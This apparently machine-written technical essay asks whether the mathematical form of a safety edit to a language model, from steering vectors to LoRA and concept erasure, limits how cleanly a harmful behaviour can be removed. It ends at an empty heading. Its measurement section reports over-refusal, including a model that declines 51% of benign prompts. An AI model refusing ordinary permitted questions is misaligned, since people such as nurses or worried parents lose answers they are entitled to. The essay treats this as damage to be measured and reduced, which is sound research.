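# Does the Form of a Safety Edit Limit What It Can Remove Without Collateral Damage?

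## What a safety edit is and the forms it can take

A safety edit is a targeted change to a trained AI model, meant to stop one unwanted behaviour and leave the rest alone. Suppose a chatbot will explain how to secretly poison someone with a drug, and its developer wants to remove those instructions. But a nurse who asks about the toxic dose of the same drug, or a parent whose child has just swallowed it, still needs an answer, and a refusal could do harm. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) builds a benchmark from queries of this kind and pairs each with an expected safe behaviour: refusing the harmful details, redirecting the user with a caution, or giving general guidance.

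The poisoner's questions are the target inputs, on which the edit should change the model's behaviour. The nurse's and the parent's questions are kept inputs, on which behaviour should stay the same, and any change there is collateral damage. The two groups share most of their vocabulary and much of their pharmacology. Many safety edits are mathematically very simple, and some only add one fixed list of numbers at one point inside the model. The question here is whether that simplicity is the reason they do damage.

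### Activations, layers and weights

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, which is a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at a given layer for a given input is called the activation, written h. A layer mostly multiplies matrices: it computes Wh + b, where the weight matrix W (a grid of numbers) and the bias vector b are fixed in training. The model applies simple nonlinear functions between the multiplications. Each layer adds its result to its input, and this running sum, called the residual stream, carries information through the stack. The model turns the final sum into a probability for every possible next token. An edit can act on the activations, which differ from input to input, or on the weights, which are the same for every input.

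Most simple edits assume that a concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of activations. If v is a vector of length one in that direction, the number vᵀh (the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors) measures how far the activation h extends along it. The assumption holds only approximately, since some models represent the days of the week, for example, as a circle.

### The forms, from a fixed vector to full retraining

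The simplest form is the steering vector:

h → h + av

The number a sets the strength of the edit. One common way to find v is to run the model on prompts that bring out the behaviour and on prompts that do not, then subtract the average activation of the second set from that of the first. Another is to train v directly on examples of the wanted behaviour.

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding a fixed vector is the same operation as changing a bias, because (Wh + b) + av = Wh + (b + av). This is compatible with the claim in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) that a constant offset cannot be absorbed into the weights, because models usually have no bias in the right place. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) examined 18 language models and found no bias terms in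 13 of them. The other five have biases only inside the attention step (the part of a layer that moves information between tokens), and none has one at a layer's output. The paper also proves, for the layer design that 16 of the 18 share, that no change to a layer's attention parameters can produce the same effect as a nonzero constant shift at that layer's output. To make a steering vector permanent in such a model, the developer has to add a new bias.

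A projection edit deletes whatever part of the activation lies along v:

h → h − v(vᵀh)

If v has length one, the new activation's component along v is exactly zero. A steering vector shifts every activation by the same amount, but a projection subtracts each activation's own component along v, so an activation with no such component doesn't change. To remove several directions at once, we compute h − RRᵀh, where R is a matrix with those directions as perpendicular unit columns.

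A projection can be built into the existing weights, so it needs no new bias. If a matrix W writes the vector Wz into the residual stream, projecting the result gives Wz − v(vᵀWz), which equals (W − vvᵀW)z. Replacing W with W − vvᵀW therefore has the same effect and adds no computation when the model runs. The correction vvᵀW is a column times a row, so its rank, the number of independent directions it acts on, is one. For k deleted directions, the rank is at most k. To keep v out of the residual stream, the developer must make this replacement in every matrix that writes to the stream. Glass and colleagues list these as typically the token embedding and two output matrices in each layer. Before the idea was applied to refusals, *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation* (2023) multiplied a projection into such a matrix to remove a subspace linked to social bias.

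A rank-one weight edit generalises that correction by letting the developer choose both halves:

W → W + uvᵀ

For an input h, the matrix now produces Wh + u(vᵀh). Here v is an input direction, no longer the direction being deleted. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the input direction determines which activations trigger the edit, while the output direction u determines what the edit writes. The best-known example is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). ROME treats a weight matrix as a memory that maps keys to values. It takes the activation for a subject as the key, searches for a value that would make the model output a different fact about that subject, and adds the rank-one matrix that makes the key produce the value. Each edit changes one fact in one direction, so changing what the model gives as Seattle's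 landmark doesn't change where it says the Space Needle is.

LoRA, which stands for low-rank adaptation, allows r directions in place of one:

W → W + BA

A has r rows and B has r columns, where r is small, often 8 or 16, and ordinary training on examples sets both. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the method as a way to adapt large models with few computing resources, and a LoRA patch is a safety edit made this way. If μ is the average activation that enters the edited matrix, then BAh = BAμ + BA(h − μ), so every LoRA patch adds a constant vector, as steering does, plus a remainder that varies with the input. Gröger and colleagues use this split to measure how much of a patch's effect a constant vector could have produced.

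Full fine-tuning drops the limit on rank and lets training change every weight:

W → W + ΔW

*LoRA* states that a LoRA patch on all weight matrices roughly recovers this freedom if its rank r equals the full rank of the matrices and training also adjusts the biases.

The last form differs in kind. A conditional edit contains a test of the input:

h → h + g(h)av

Here g(h) is 1 if the activation passes the test and 0 otherwise. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version called conditional activation steering, in which the test uses a second vector c, extracted from contrasting prompts such as harmful and harmless requests. The edit computes how closely h aligns with c and switches on when the result crosses a threshold. The change made by a rank-one edit also depends on the input, but it scales in proportion to vᵀh instead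 of switching fully on or off at a threshold.

The forms differ enormously in how many free parameters they have. The counts below are for a single vector or a single square matrix in a model whose activations have 4,096 entries.

| Form | What it adds for input h | Numbers to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | av | 4,096 |
| Projection edit, one direction | −v(vᵀh) | 4,096 |
| Conditional steering vector | av or nothing | 8,193 |
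| Rank-one weight edit | u(vᵀh) | 8,192 |
| LoRA patch, r = 8 | BAh | 65,536 |
| Full fine-tuning | ΔWh | 16,777,216 |

An edit is this simple only within the layer it changes. Developers often apply an edit at many layers at once, and the later layers are nonlinear, so even a constant shift at one layer can change the final answers to two inputs in different ways.

### Measuring removal and damage

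Researchers usually measure removal as the share of target inputs on which the unwanted behaviour still appears. For an edit that acts on refusals, Glass and colleagues give the model 100 harmful prompts and have a second language model label each response as a refusal or as compliance. For image generators, *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) generates 100 images of the erased concept and runs a detector to count those that still show it. The measured share depends on how the question is asked. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) found models that refuse a direct question but pick out the true answer when asked yes or no, so they define success by the worst case over several question formats.

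Damage has no single natural measure because an edit can affect anything else the model does. The most common check is to run general benchmarks before and after the edit. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tracks MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (commonsense), and accepts a dose only if a cautious statistical estimate of the loss on each stays within a budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) add fluency, relevance to the instruction, mathematics, social bias and truthfulness. Benchmarks detect damage only to the abilities they test, and Raj found that edits within the budget could still harm other abilities. It helps to test abilities closer to the one being removed. When Proud and Fram try to remove a model's ability to program in Perl, they require that success rates in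 Python and Bash, two neighbouring languages, fall by less than 0.10.

For safety edits, the most informative neighbour is often a harmless question that sounds dangerous. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) uses two sets of such questions, XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard. The share of them that a model declines is its false refusal rate. A refusal rate on harmful prompts means little without the false refusal rate. For example, *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) reports a model that refuses 97% of unsafe prompts but also 51% of benign ones.

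A more general measure compares the model's output probabilities directly. If P is the original model's distribution over the next token and Q the edited model's, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

with the sum running over all possible next tokens x. It is zero when the edit has changed nothing and grows as the two distributions move apart. Averaged over unrelated prompts, it picks up small shifts that no benchmark would register, though it cannot tell a harmful shift from an innocuous rewording. A different approach names the side effects one by one: *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) builds a matrix whose entries give how much steering each behaviour raises or lowers each of 67 behaviours.

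For image models, researchers check whether the concepts that should remain still look right. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* measures the distance between the edited and the original model's images, both for concepts from the same domain as the erased one and for 5,000 everyday captions from the COCO dataset. The same-domain check is important because, as *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) argues, most COCO concepts have little to do with the erased one, so a good COCO score can hide heavy damage to similar concepts.

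### Comparing damage at equal removal

Nearly every edit has an adjustable strength, such as the dose of a steering vector or the learning rate or number of training steps for a trained edit. At zero strength, the edit removes nothing and does no damage, and increasing the strength tends to increase both removal and damage. Suppose a steering vector removes 60% of the target behaviour and lowers a benchmark score by one point, while a LoRA patch removes 95% and lowers it by four. These results don't show which form does less damage, because a vector strong enough to remove 95% might lower the score by two points or twenty. Their damage can be compared only when both edits remove the same amount on the same test.

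Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, applies the rule to unlearning, the attempt to make a model forget part of its training data. To fall within a band fixed in advance, a model must have accuracy of at most 0.15 on the forgotten facts, accuracy of at least 0.8 times the original on retained facts, and perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text) of at most 1.2 times the original. Kaleem compares each method at its first checkpoint inside the band and excludes methods that never reach it. Without this exclusion, an edit too weak to remove the behaviour would pass as harmless.

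One can also hold damage equal and compare removal. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) does this by blending the weights of the original and edited models, using the largest share of edited weights that keeps performance on other data close to its original level. Yang and colleagues trace the whole curve of side effects against target effect, which is better still because two curves may cross, and a comparison at a single matched point would miss the crossing.

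### Three candidate causes of damage

An edit that does real damage at a fair level of removal may do so because of its form. For a steering vector, this would mean that no choice of vector could have spared the kept inputs, but a richer edit could have. A richer form that does less damage at equal removal in the same model would be evidence for this, as would a proof that no edit of the simpler form can succeed. Lee and colleagues provide the first kind of evidence by contrasting a plain refusal vector, which raises refusals on all inputs, with a conditional one, which largely spares harmless prompts.

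Another possible cause of collateral damage is entanglement, where wanted and unwanted behaviours rely on the same directions or components inside the model. If later layers read a wanted behaviour along a direction w, adding av changes that reading by a(wᵀv), which is zero only when w and v are perpendicular. A space with 4,096 dimensions holds at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the theory that networks represent more features than this, using directions that overlap. If entanglement is the cause, damage should fall mostly on behaviours whose representations lie close to the target's, and it should persist as the form of the edit gets richer.

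The boundary between these two causes is not sharp. Shi and colleagues work through an example in which two features share a single dimension. Every linear readout loses at least half the variance of each feature, but a simple nonlinear readout recovers both almost perfectly when the features are rarely active. A linear edit can't separate features that overlap in this way, but a conditional edit might, so the overlap is partly a limit of form. Entanglement is clearly the cause when target and kept inputs produce practically the same activation, because then no edit at that point, whatever its form, can treat them differently.

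The remaining possibility is that a good edit of the same simple form exists, but the method did not find it. A second edit of the same form, built another way, would reveal this if it did much better. Gröger and colleagues give reason to take this possibility seriously, since the constant vectors they trained produced the intended behaviour far more often than constant vectors extracted from activations by the standard methods.

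In these tests, a simple edit that removes the behaviour cleanly shows that its form was adequate for that case, but one that fails leaves all three explanations open. Further failures make it less likely that a good edit of that form exists, but only a proof can rule one out. Comparisons with richer forms need similar care. Full fine-tuning can make any change that a projection, rank-one edit or LoRA patch makes to the same weights, so if it does more damage than one of them at equal removal, the search missed a better edit, and the result is not evidence for the simpler form.

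## What each form of edit can separate in principle

The damage an edit does shows a limit of its form only if no other edit of that form could have done better. We can work out mathematically what the best edit of each form can achieve, and an example with two numbers per activation shows most of the answer.

### A worked example

Suppose the activations at some layer have two coordinates, where h₁ measures medical context and h₂ measures how dangerous the topic is. The layer uses them to compute a single number, the model's readiness to give a detailed answer. The poisoner's question has a dangerous topic and no medical context, so its activation is U = (0, 1). The edit must lower the output by 2 at U and leave it unchanged at every kept input.

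With one kept input, A = (1, 0), a question about storing vaccines, a constant shift fails because it changes the output by the same amount at U and at A. The shift with the least squared error is −1, which makes half the wanted change at U and an equally large unwanted change at A. A rank-one linear edit succeeds by adding −2h₂, which is −2 at U and 0 at A. The same loss occurs in language models when a LoRA patch is converted into a steering vector. The patch changes the activations by an amount that depends on the input, so the method in *First-Order Steering* (2026) uses the fixed vector that best fits those changes on average over a sample of activations.

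The nurse's question about a toxic dose has both medical context and a dangerous topic, so B = (1, 1). Because B = A + U, a linear edit changes the output at B by the sum of its changes at A and U, here 0 + (−2) = −2. Every linear edit that stops the poisoner and leaves A unchanged therefore stops the nurse too. Adding a constant to a linear edit can avoid this. For example, the edit 2h₁ − 2 changes the output by −2 at U and by 0 at both A and B.

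That edit also subtracts 2 from every question without medical context, including harmless ones. So add C = (0, 0), a question about train times. Now A + U = B + C, and for any linear-plus-constant edit the changes at A and U must add up to the same total as the changes at B and C. The required totals are −2 and 0, so no such edit exists. The best compromise is h₁ − h₂ − ½, which misses the required change by ½ at each of the four inputs. A single gated unit has no such trouble:

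−2 · ReLU(h₂ − h₁)

ReLU(x) equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The difference h₂ − h₁ is 1 at U and either 0 or −1 at the kept inputs, so the output changes only at U. A conditional edit that subtracts 2 whenever h₂ − h₁ exceeds ½ would work equally well.

Finally, a toxicology lecturer's question might happen to produce the activation (0, 1), the same as U. An edit at this layer computes its change from the activation alone, so it can't give −2 for the poisoner and 0 for the lecturer, whatever its form. The developer would have to edit at a layer or token position where the two questions still produce different activations. If the activations were the same at every token position of a layer, all later computation would be the same too, and the original model would already give both people the same answer. Near-collisions are probably more common. If two activations are a small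 distance ε apart, an edit that separates them has to change its output by 2 over that distance, so small, irrelevant differences in wording will also change its output.

| Form of edit | A kept | A and B kept | A, B and C kept | Also an input identical to U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant shift | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Linear, any rank | works | fails | fails | fails |
| Linear plus constant | works | works | fails | fails |
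| One gated unit | works | works | works | fails |

Linearity caused the failure at B and, even with a constant allowed, at C. Entanglement caused the failure in the lecturer case. Rank caused none of these failures. The weight matrix here has a single row, so its rank can't exceed one, and full fine-tuning of that row has no more freedom than a rank-one edit.

### The span condition

The reasoning about B carries over to layers of any size. Put the activations of all the inputs side by side as the columns of a matrix X, and the required output changes as the columns of a matrix R. A linear edit Δ is exact if ΔX = R. Such an edit exists if and only if, for every list of weights z,

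Xz = 0 implies Rz = 0

In words, whenever a weighted sum of activations is zero, the same weighted sum of required changes must also be zero. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves an equivalent statement for a model that looks up a stored vector for each short word sequence and adds the vectors. Two phrasings that use the same stored vectors always receive the same change, so no exact update exists if they require different changes. In that case, the method looks for a least-squares compromise.

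A safety edit requires zero change at every kept input, which simplifies the condition. If a weighted sum of target activations equals some weighted sum of kept activations, then the required changes at those targets, summed with the same weights, must be zero. In the example, the target activation U equals B − A, where A and B are kept, but the required change at U is −2, so the condition fails.

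The condition also covers the other forms if we extend each activation with whatever else the edit can use. For a linear edit with a constant, we append a 1 to every activation. U, A and B become (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1), none of which is a weighted sum of the others, so an exact edit exists. If we include C, which becomes (0, 0, 1), then U = B + C − A and the edit fails. Appending ReLU(h₂ − h₁) as another coordinate makes U independent of the others again. But no coordinate computed from the activation can separate two identical activations, because it will be the same for both.

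When the condition holds, the minimum rank of an exact edit is the rank of R. Δ has to produce the changes in R, so its rank can't be lower, and the formula Δ = RX⁺ gives an exact edit with that rank (X⁺ is the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix). The minimum therefore depends on how many independent output directions the required changes have, not on the number of inputs. If the edit pushes every target input along one refusal direction, rank one is enough for a million targets and a million kept inputs. If it has to produce three safe behaviours, each with its own fixed direction, rank three is enough. When the condition fails, no linear edit of that layer is exact, even at full rank.

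When the kept activations span the whole space, the condition rules out every nonzero linear edit, because an edit that is zero on all of them is zero everywhere. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, any 4,096 linearly independent activations span the space, and a developer usually wants to protect far more inputs than that. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) note in *BetaEdit* that the kept activations in language models typically do span the space. Methods designed to edit only in unused directions therefore use an approximation: they treat directions in which the kept activations are very weak as unused. Over 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B, this approximation increasingly disturbed the kept knowledge, often more than MEMIT did, an older method that only penalises such disturbance.

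In *When Successful Knowledge Graph Edits Displace Correct Answers*, Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted how often an exact edit exists. An exact edit had to lift an answer into the top ten while leaving the edited entity's score unchanged in other queries about the same relation. They studied knowledge graph embeddings, which are much simpler than language models. Each entity has a vector, and the model scores a possible fact such as "Marie Curie, occupation, chemist" by combining vectors. In three of the five kinds of model they tested, the score is linear in the edited vector, so the linear theory holds exactly. For 15 of the 16 relations with at least 1,000 protected facts, the constraints spanned all 256 dimensions. Of 11,339 possible corrections in one of the linear models, 6,410 failed because the constraints left no free direction, and 4,738 failed because the free directions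 had no effect on the target's score. Only 191 corrections, or 1.7%, had an exact edit, and all 191 worked without measured damage.

Harmless edits may be more common than exact ones. When Lai and colleagues protected only the strongest constraint directions, about a third of edits succeeded without pushing any protected answer out of the top ten, compared with 23% for unprotected edits and about 1.3% for exact ones. A protected answer can stay in the top ten even if some scores move a little. Similarly, the compromise edit in the worked example lowers the nurse's score by ½, which changes the model's answer only if that score was already close to a refusal. When the span condition fails, some change at the kept inputs is unavoidable, but the damage from the best approximate edit could be anything from trivial to severe.

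This problem also differs from concept erasure, which aims to prevent any linear readout from recovering the concept and has its own theorems.

### More concepts than dimensions

A more general argument for unavoidable damage starts from concepts instead of particular inputs. Since d dimensions hold at most d mutually perpendicular directions, some concepts must overlap in a model that has more than d of them, and steering along one of those changes the reading of another. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, give an example in which the three concepts are flipping the sign of a point's X, Y or Z coordinate. The three can change independently, and their directions can all be perpendicular in three dimensions but not in two. Gao and colleagues conclude that interference is a geometric constraint that better steering vectors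 can't remove, and they base their account of erratic steering on it.

The argument is correct, but the overlap that it forces is small. The survey by Shi and colleagues gives the Welch bound: among n directions of length one in d dimensions, some pair has an overlap (the absolute value of vᵀw) of at least

√((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

With 4,096 dimensions and a million concepts, this comes to about 0.016, or 1/64. If the directions are spread evenly, the typical overlap is also about 1/64, so a steering vector with dose a shifts the reading of a typical other concept by about a/64. If we tolerate small overlaps, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the dimension. From counting alone, we should therefore expect faint damage spread over very many concepts. Heavy damage to one neighbouring behaviour requires a much larger overlap between two particular directions, which must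 come from what the model learned. Shi and colleagues describe toy models in which features that often occur together can end up with positively aligned directions. Drug doses and poisoning seem likely to be such features, but only measurements on a real model could confirm it.

Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions. It works because features are usually sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any one input. A reading along one feature's direction picks up interference only from the other features active at the time. For k active features of equal strength and random sign in d dimensions, the total interference is roughly √(k/d) times the strength of one feature. With 50 active features in 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.11, small enough that the feature can still be read easily. If a million features were active at once, the interference would be nearly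 16 times the signal.

A ReLU can remove much of the remaining interference. Shi and colleagues work through three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart, so each pair has an inner product of −½. When one feature is active at strength t, the readings along the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and the decoder recovers all three features exactly from two dimensions. But if all three are active at the same strength, their directions sum to zero, and the activation is the same as with no active features. No decoder can distinguish these two cases, and no edit at that layer can treat them differently. For larger numbers of features, a single linear map needs a number of dimensions that grows almost as k² to recover every combination of up to k active features. Nonlinear methods that search for the active features can do this with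 a number roughly proportional to k, if the directions are suitably arranged.

Sparsity therefore weakens the counting argument, but it helps some forms of edit more than others. A gated edit can stay off when there is only weak interference from overlapping features, and act only when the target feature is clearly present. A linear edit has no threshold, so it responds in proportion to any interference. A steering vector benefits least, because it adds the same vector on every input, including those where the target feature is absent.

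### Simple edits inside a nonlinear network

The edits discussed so far act directly on the output. In a language model, further layers process the result of an edit, which changes what even the simplest form of edit can do.

Suppose the small model in the worked example already contains a hidden unit that computes ReLU(h₂ − h₁ − 1) and feeds into the output with weight −2. The unit is zero on U, A, B and C, so it has no effect on them. Raising its bias by 1 adds the term −2 · ReLU(h₂ − h₁) to the output, which is the gated edit that solved the problem. This edit is only a constant shift, which couldn't even handle A when we applied it directly to the output. It works here because the network already contained a suitable test of the input, and the shift lowered its threshold.

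Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, study networks with one hidden layer whose weights are fixed at random, so that only the biases of the hidden units are trained. They prove that if the layer is wide enough, then with high probability some choice of biases makes the network approximate any given continuous function as closely as we like on a bounded set of inputs. The proof uses the biases to switch off every unit except a subset that happens to compute the right function. In an experiment with 32,000 hidden units, they trained a separate set of biases for each of seven image-classification tasks. This did about as well as full training on most of the tasks, with 32,000 trained numbers per task instead of roughly 25 million.

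A steering vector is still limited in what it can do. As Xu and colleagues point out, steering amounts to a change of bias, but it shifts a layer's hidden units only in the combinations that one vector allows, and it shifts them all at once, including units that other behaviours need. The proof also uses enormously wide networks, and Williams and colleagues call their theorem a statement of existence, not of scaling.

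Low-rank edits combine in a similar way. Consider two weight matrices with a ReLU between them. After patches Δ₁ and Δ₂, the network computes

(W₂ + Δ₂) ReLU((W₁ + Δ₁)h)

The patch Δ₁ can change which hidden units are on for a given input, and Δ₂ then acts on the altered result, so the total change in output is not linear in h even though each patch is linear in its own input. Attention in a transformer adds further nonlinearity because it multiplies activations by one another. The span condition still holds for each patched matrix and its immediate output, but it no longer limits the model's final answers.

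### What LoRA patches can express

Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, work out how much rank is enough to turn one network into another. They begin with a linear network of L layers, each with a patch of rank at most R. Let E be the difference between the target matrix and the product of the original layers. If the matrices involved are invertible, the smallest achievable error is the (RL + 1)-th singular value of E. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its independent directions, from largest to smallest. Ranks therefore add up across layers, and the match is exact once RL reaches the rank of E. *Structural Correspondence and Universal Approximation in Diagonal plus Low-Rank Neural Networks* (2026) proves a similar result for a stack of L rank-r factors applied to one invertible matrix. The stack can produce every update of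 rank up to Lr, and no others.

For networks with ReLUs, Zeng and Lee show that suitable patches make the original network equal to the target on every input in a bounded set, if

R ≥ width × (depth of target / depth of original)

The proof assigns a block of the original's layers to each layer of the target. It raises the biases within the block until every ReLU except the last stays on, which makes the block behave like a linear network, and then applies the result for linear networks. If the original has 32 layers of width 4,096 and the target has two layers, rank 256 is enough. If the target also has 32 layers, the formula gives 4,096, which is full rank.

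These figures apply when the target is unrelated to the original. When the two are similar, the differences between them have lower rank, so the patches can too. In small tests on networks of width 16, where the formula gives rank 8, the error was close to zero at rank 8 and above, and networks pretrained on related data needed a lower rank.

Patches with a rank of half the embedding size (the length of the activation vectors), applied mainly to the attention matrices, are enough to turn one transformer into another of the same size. For a model with 4,096-entry activations, that rank is 2,048, whereas developers often use 8 or 16. This gap is not evidence that rank 8 is too low for a safety edit, because the theorem gives only a sufficient rank, and a safety edit requires a much smaller change than turning one arbitrary model into another. The theorem also assumes invertible weight matrices,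 adjustable biases and no skip connections (the links that form the residual stream). Language models have skip connections, and most of the models that Gröger and colleagues examined have no biases. Zeng and Lee's result is best read as showing that depth makes low-rank patches far more expressive than a single low-rank matrix, not as a guarantee for any current model.

Zeng and Lee also prove that the location of an edit can matter more than its size. If the original network is random and its first layer stays fixed, then almost surely no change to the later layers, even at full rank, can make it match a single-layer target network. A random layer followed by a ReLU maps a whole region of inputs to the same activation, so later layers can't separate those inputs.

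*How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?* (Conangla Planes, 2026) examines how closely a patch can approximate a target update when its rank is too low for an exact match. It considers the query matrix of one attention head, which helps determine which earlier tokens the model attends to, and bounds the KL divergence between the target's attention probabilities and those of the best rank-r patch. The error depends on the part of the update that rank r leaves out, with each direction weighted by how strongly the task's inputs activate it. Omitting even a large component therefore adds no error if no input activates it. The required rank can be lower still because the function that turns attention scores into probabilities flattens out at extreme values. In one family of examples, matching the scores takes rank k, but rank k − ⌊k/3⌋ can match the probabilities as closely as desired. However, the upper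 and lower bounds can be far apart, differing by a factor of about 20,000 for one illustrative choice of constants. They also concern only one head's attention, and the effect on the model's answers could be larger or smaller.

### Why training may miss an edit that exists

Zeng and Lee exclude optimisation and generalisation from their analysis, so their theorem doesn't show whether training would find the patches. Training might fail to reach the lowest loss, or it might reach it with an edit that does damage elsewhere.

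The first seems less of a problem. Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025), in *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum*, assume that full fine-tuning has a best solution of low rank and that the loss is well behaved around it. Under these assumptions, LoRA training ends either at a best solution or at a poor one with high rank and large weights. They argue that the poor outcome is unlikely because developers usually start the patch at zero and penalise large weights, and that a developer would notice it if it occurred. Nguyen-Chi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape*, make weaker assumptions and prove that low-rank best solutions exist, but can't rule out that training gets stuck elsewhere.

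The more serious problem for collateral damage is that two patches can fit the training data equally well but act very differently on other inputs. The training loss depends on a patch T only through the product TH, where H contains the activations of the training inputs at the patched layer, so patches with the same TH have the same loss. Nguyen-Chi and colleagues use this fact in their proofs.

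The worked example shows how this leads to damage. Suppose the developer trains a linear-plus-constant edit on U and A only, and forgets the nurse. Both −2h₂ and 2h₁ − 2 fit the training data perfectly, but at B the edit −2h₂ changes the output by −2 and 2h₁ − 2 leaves it alone. Ordinary gradient descent on the squared error, starting from no change, finds neither of these. It converges to the edit with the smallest coefficients that fits the data:

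(2/3)h₁ − (4/3)h₂ − 2/3

At B this gives −4/3, so the nurse loses most of the answer even though a harmless edit of exactly the same form exists.

More capacity doesn't solve this, because a richer form has even more ways to fit the same training data. *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes what a patch can express from how many examples it takes to learn it. It cites experiments in which raising the rank beyond some task-dependent point worsened performance on new inputs. In the example, adding the nurse's question to the training data leaves 2h₁ − 2 as the only linear-plus-constant edit that fits.

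## Theorems on erasing a concept from a representation

Concept erasure is meant to remove the information that activations carry about a concept, so that later layers can't use it. For instance, if a model that ranks job applicants has no information about their gender, then gender can't influence the ranking. This differs from the edits in the worked example, which target a particular output.

Let h be the activation for a randomly chosen input, and let Z be a label for the concept, such as 1 for women and 0 for men. An eraser is a function r that replaces h with r(h). It should leave no information about Z while keeping the distortion, the expected squared change E‖r(h) − h‖², as small as possible. Distortion is a proxy for collateral damage, assuming that later layers behave more normally when their input changes less. "No information" can mean either that no linear classifier can detect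 the concept or that no classifier of any kind can, and these two definitions lead to very different theorems.

### Erasure against linear classifiers

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) solved the linear version in *LEACE*. An edited activation r(h) is linearly guarded if no predictor of the concept Z with the form aᵀr(h) + c beats the best constant guess under any convex loss, such as squared error or the logistic loss that many classifiers minimise. This holds if and only if r(h) and Z have zero covariance. For a concept with two values, this means that r(h) has the same average in both groups.

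If the two groups have equal averages, every linear score has the same average m in both. Under a convex loss, always guessing m does at least as well on average as a score that varies around m. If the groups' averages differ, a linear prediction along the difference has a lower squared error than any constant.

The guarantee doesn't cover every use of a linear score. He, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a score can still rank members of one group above members of the other when the group averages are equal. Suppose the scores are −2, 1 and 1 in one group and 2, −1 and −1 in the other. Both groups average zero, yet the sign of the score correctly identifies the group in four of the six cases. A linear classifier that minimizes the logistic loss wouldn't find this rule, because its best output is a constant.

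A steering vector can't erase anything in this sense, since it moves both averages equally. The least-distortion affine map (a linear map plus a constant) that does the job is LEACE. For a two-valued concept it simplifies to

r(h) = h − δ · wᵀ(h − μ), with w = Σ⁻¹δ / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

where δ is the difference between the group averages, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix of h, which we assume has an inverse. So LEACE is a rank-one edit with a constant. Its output direction is δ, and its input direction w is the one that best separates the groups linearly.

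A projection edit along δ would also make the averages equal, but it has to use δ as its input direction too, which can distort h more than LEACE does. Suppose δ = (1, 1), and the two coordinates of h are uncorrelated with variances 1 and 9. The projection has a distortion of 5. LEACE has a distortion of only 1.8, because it weights the first coordinate by 0.9 and the noisier second coordinate by 0.1.

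An edit of unlimited complexity can do better still. EleutherAI's *Free Form LEACE* derives the least-distortion eraser among all functions of h, again requiring only zero covariance. Let f(h) be the probability that Z = 1 given the activation. The optimal edit moves each activation along the same direction δ as LEACE, but by an amount proportional to f(h) − E[Z], so it resembles a steering vector whose dose depends on the input. From the two formulas we can work out what the affine form costs. The distortion of LEACE is larger by the factor

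Var f(h) / Var ℓ(h)

where ℓ(h) is the best linear prediction of Z. If linear prediction explains 40% of the variance in Z and the best possible prediction explains 80%, LEACE has twice the distortion. If f is already linear, the extra freedom gains nothing. In practice, a developer would have to estimate f, which is hard in thousands of dimensions.

An eraser that is given the true label can shift each group's average exactly onto the overall average, but EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE* warns that this can increase the information available to nonlinear classifiers. For example, suppose h is always 0 or 1, with an average of 0.25 in one group and 0.75 in the other. Shifting both averages to 0.5 moves the first group's values to 0.25 and 1.25, and the second's to −0.25 and 0.75. Both groups had the same two values before the edit, but now every value identifies its group.

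### What a nonlinear classifier can still recover

Suppose four requests are equally common. Let h₁ be 1 if the request concerns a poison and −1 if it concerns an antidote, and let h₂ be 1 if the user wants the substance to work and −1 if the user wants to stop it from working. The harmful requests are (1, 1), helping a poison work, and (−1, −1), stopping an antidote. The harmless ones are (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

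Both pairs average (0, 0), so the covariance between h and harmfulness is already zero. LEACE changes nothing, and neither does the free-form version. But the product h₁h₂ is 1 for every harmful request and −1 for every harmless one. The next layer could easily compute something equivalent, since

ReLU(h₁ + h₂) + ReLU(−h₁ − h₂)

is 2 for harmful requests and 0 for the others.

The problem here is the goal of zero covariance, and a richer form of edit wouldn't fix it. A linear edit can erase harmfulness from this example completely by replacing (h₁, h₂) with (h₁, 0). The remaining coordinate, h₁, is 1 or −1 equally often for harmful and harmless requests, so no classifier can beat chance, but the model can then no longer distinguish someone who wants to stop a poison from someone who wants it to work.

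### A claimed impossibility theorem

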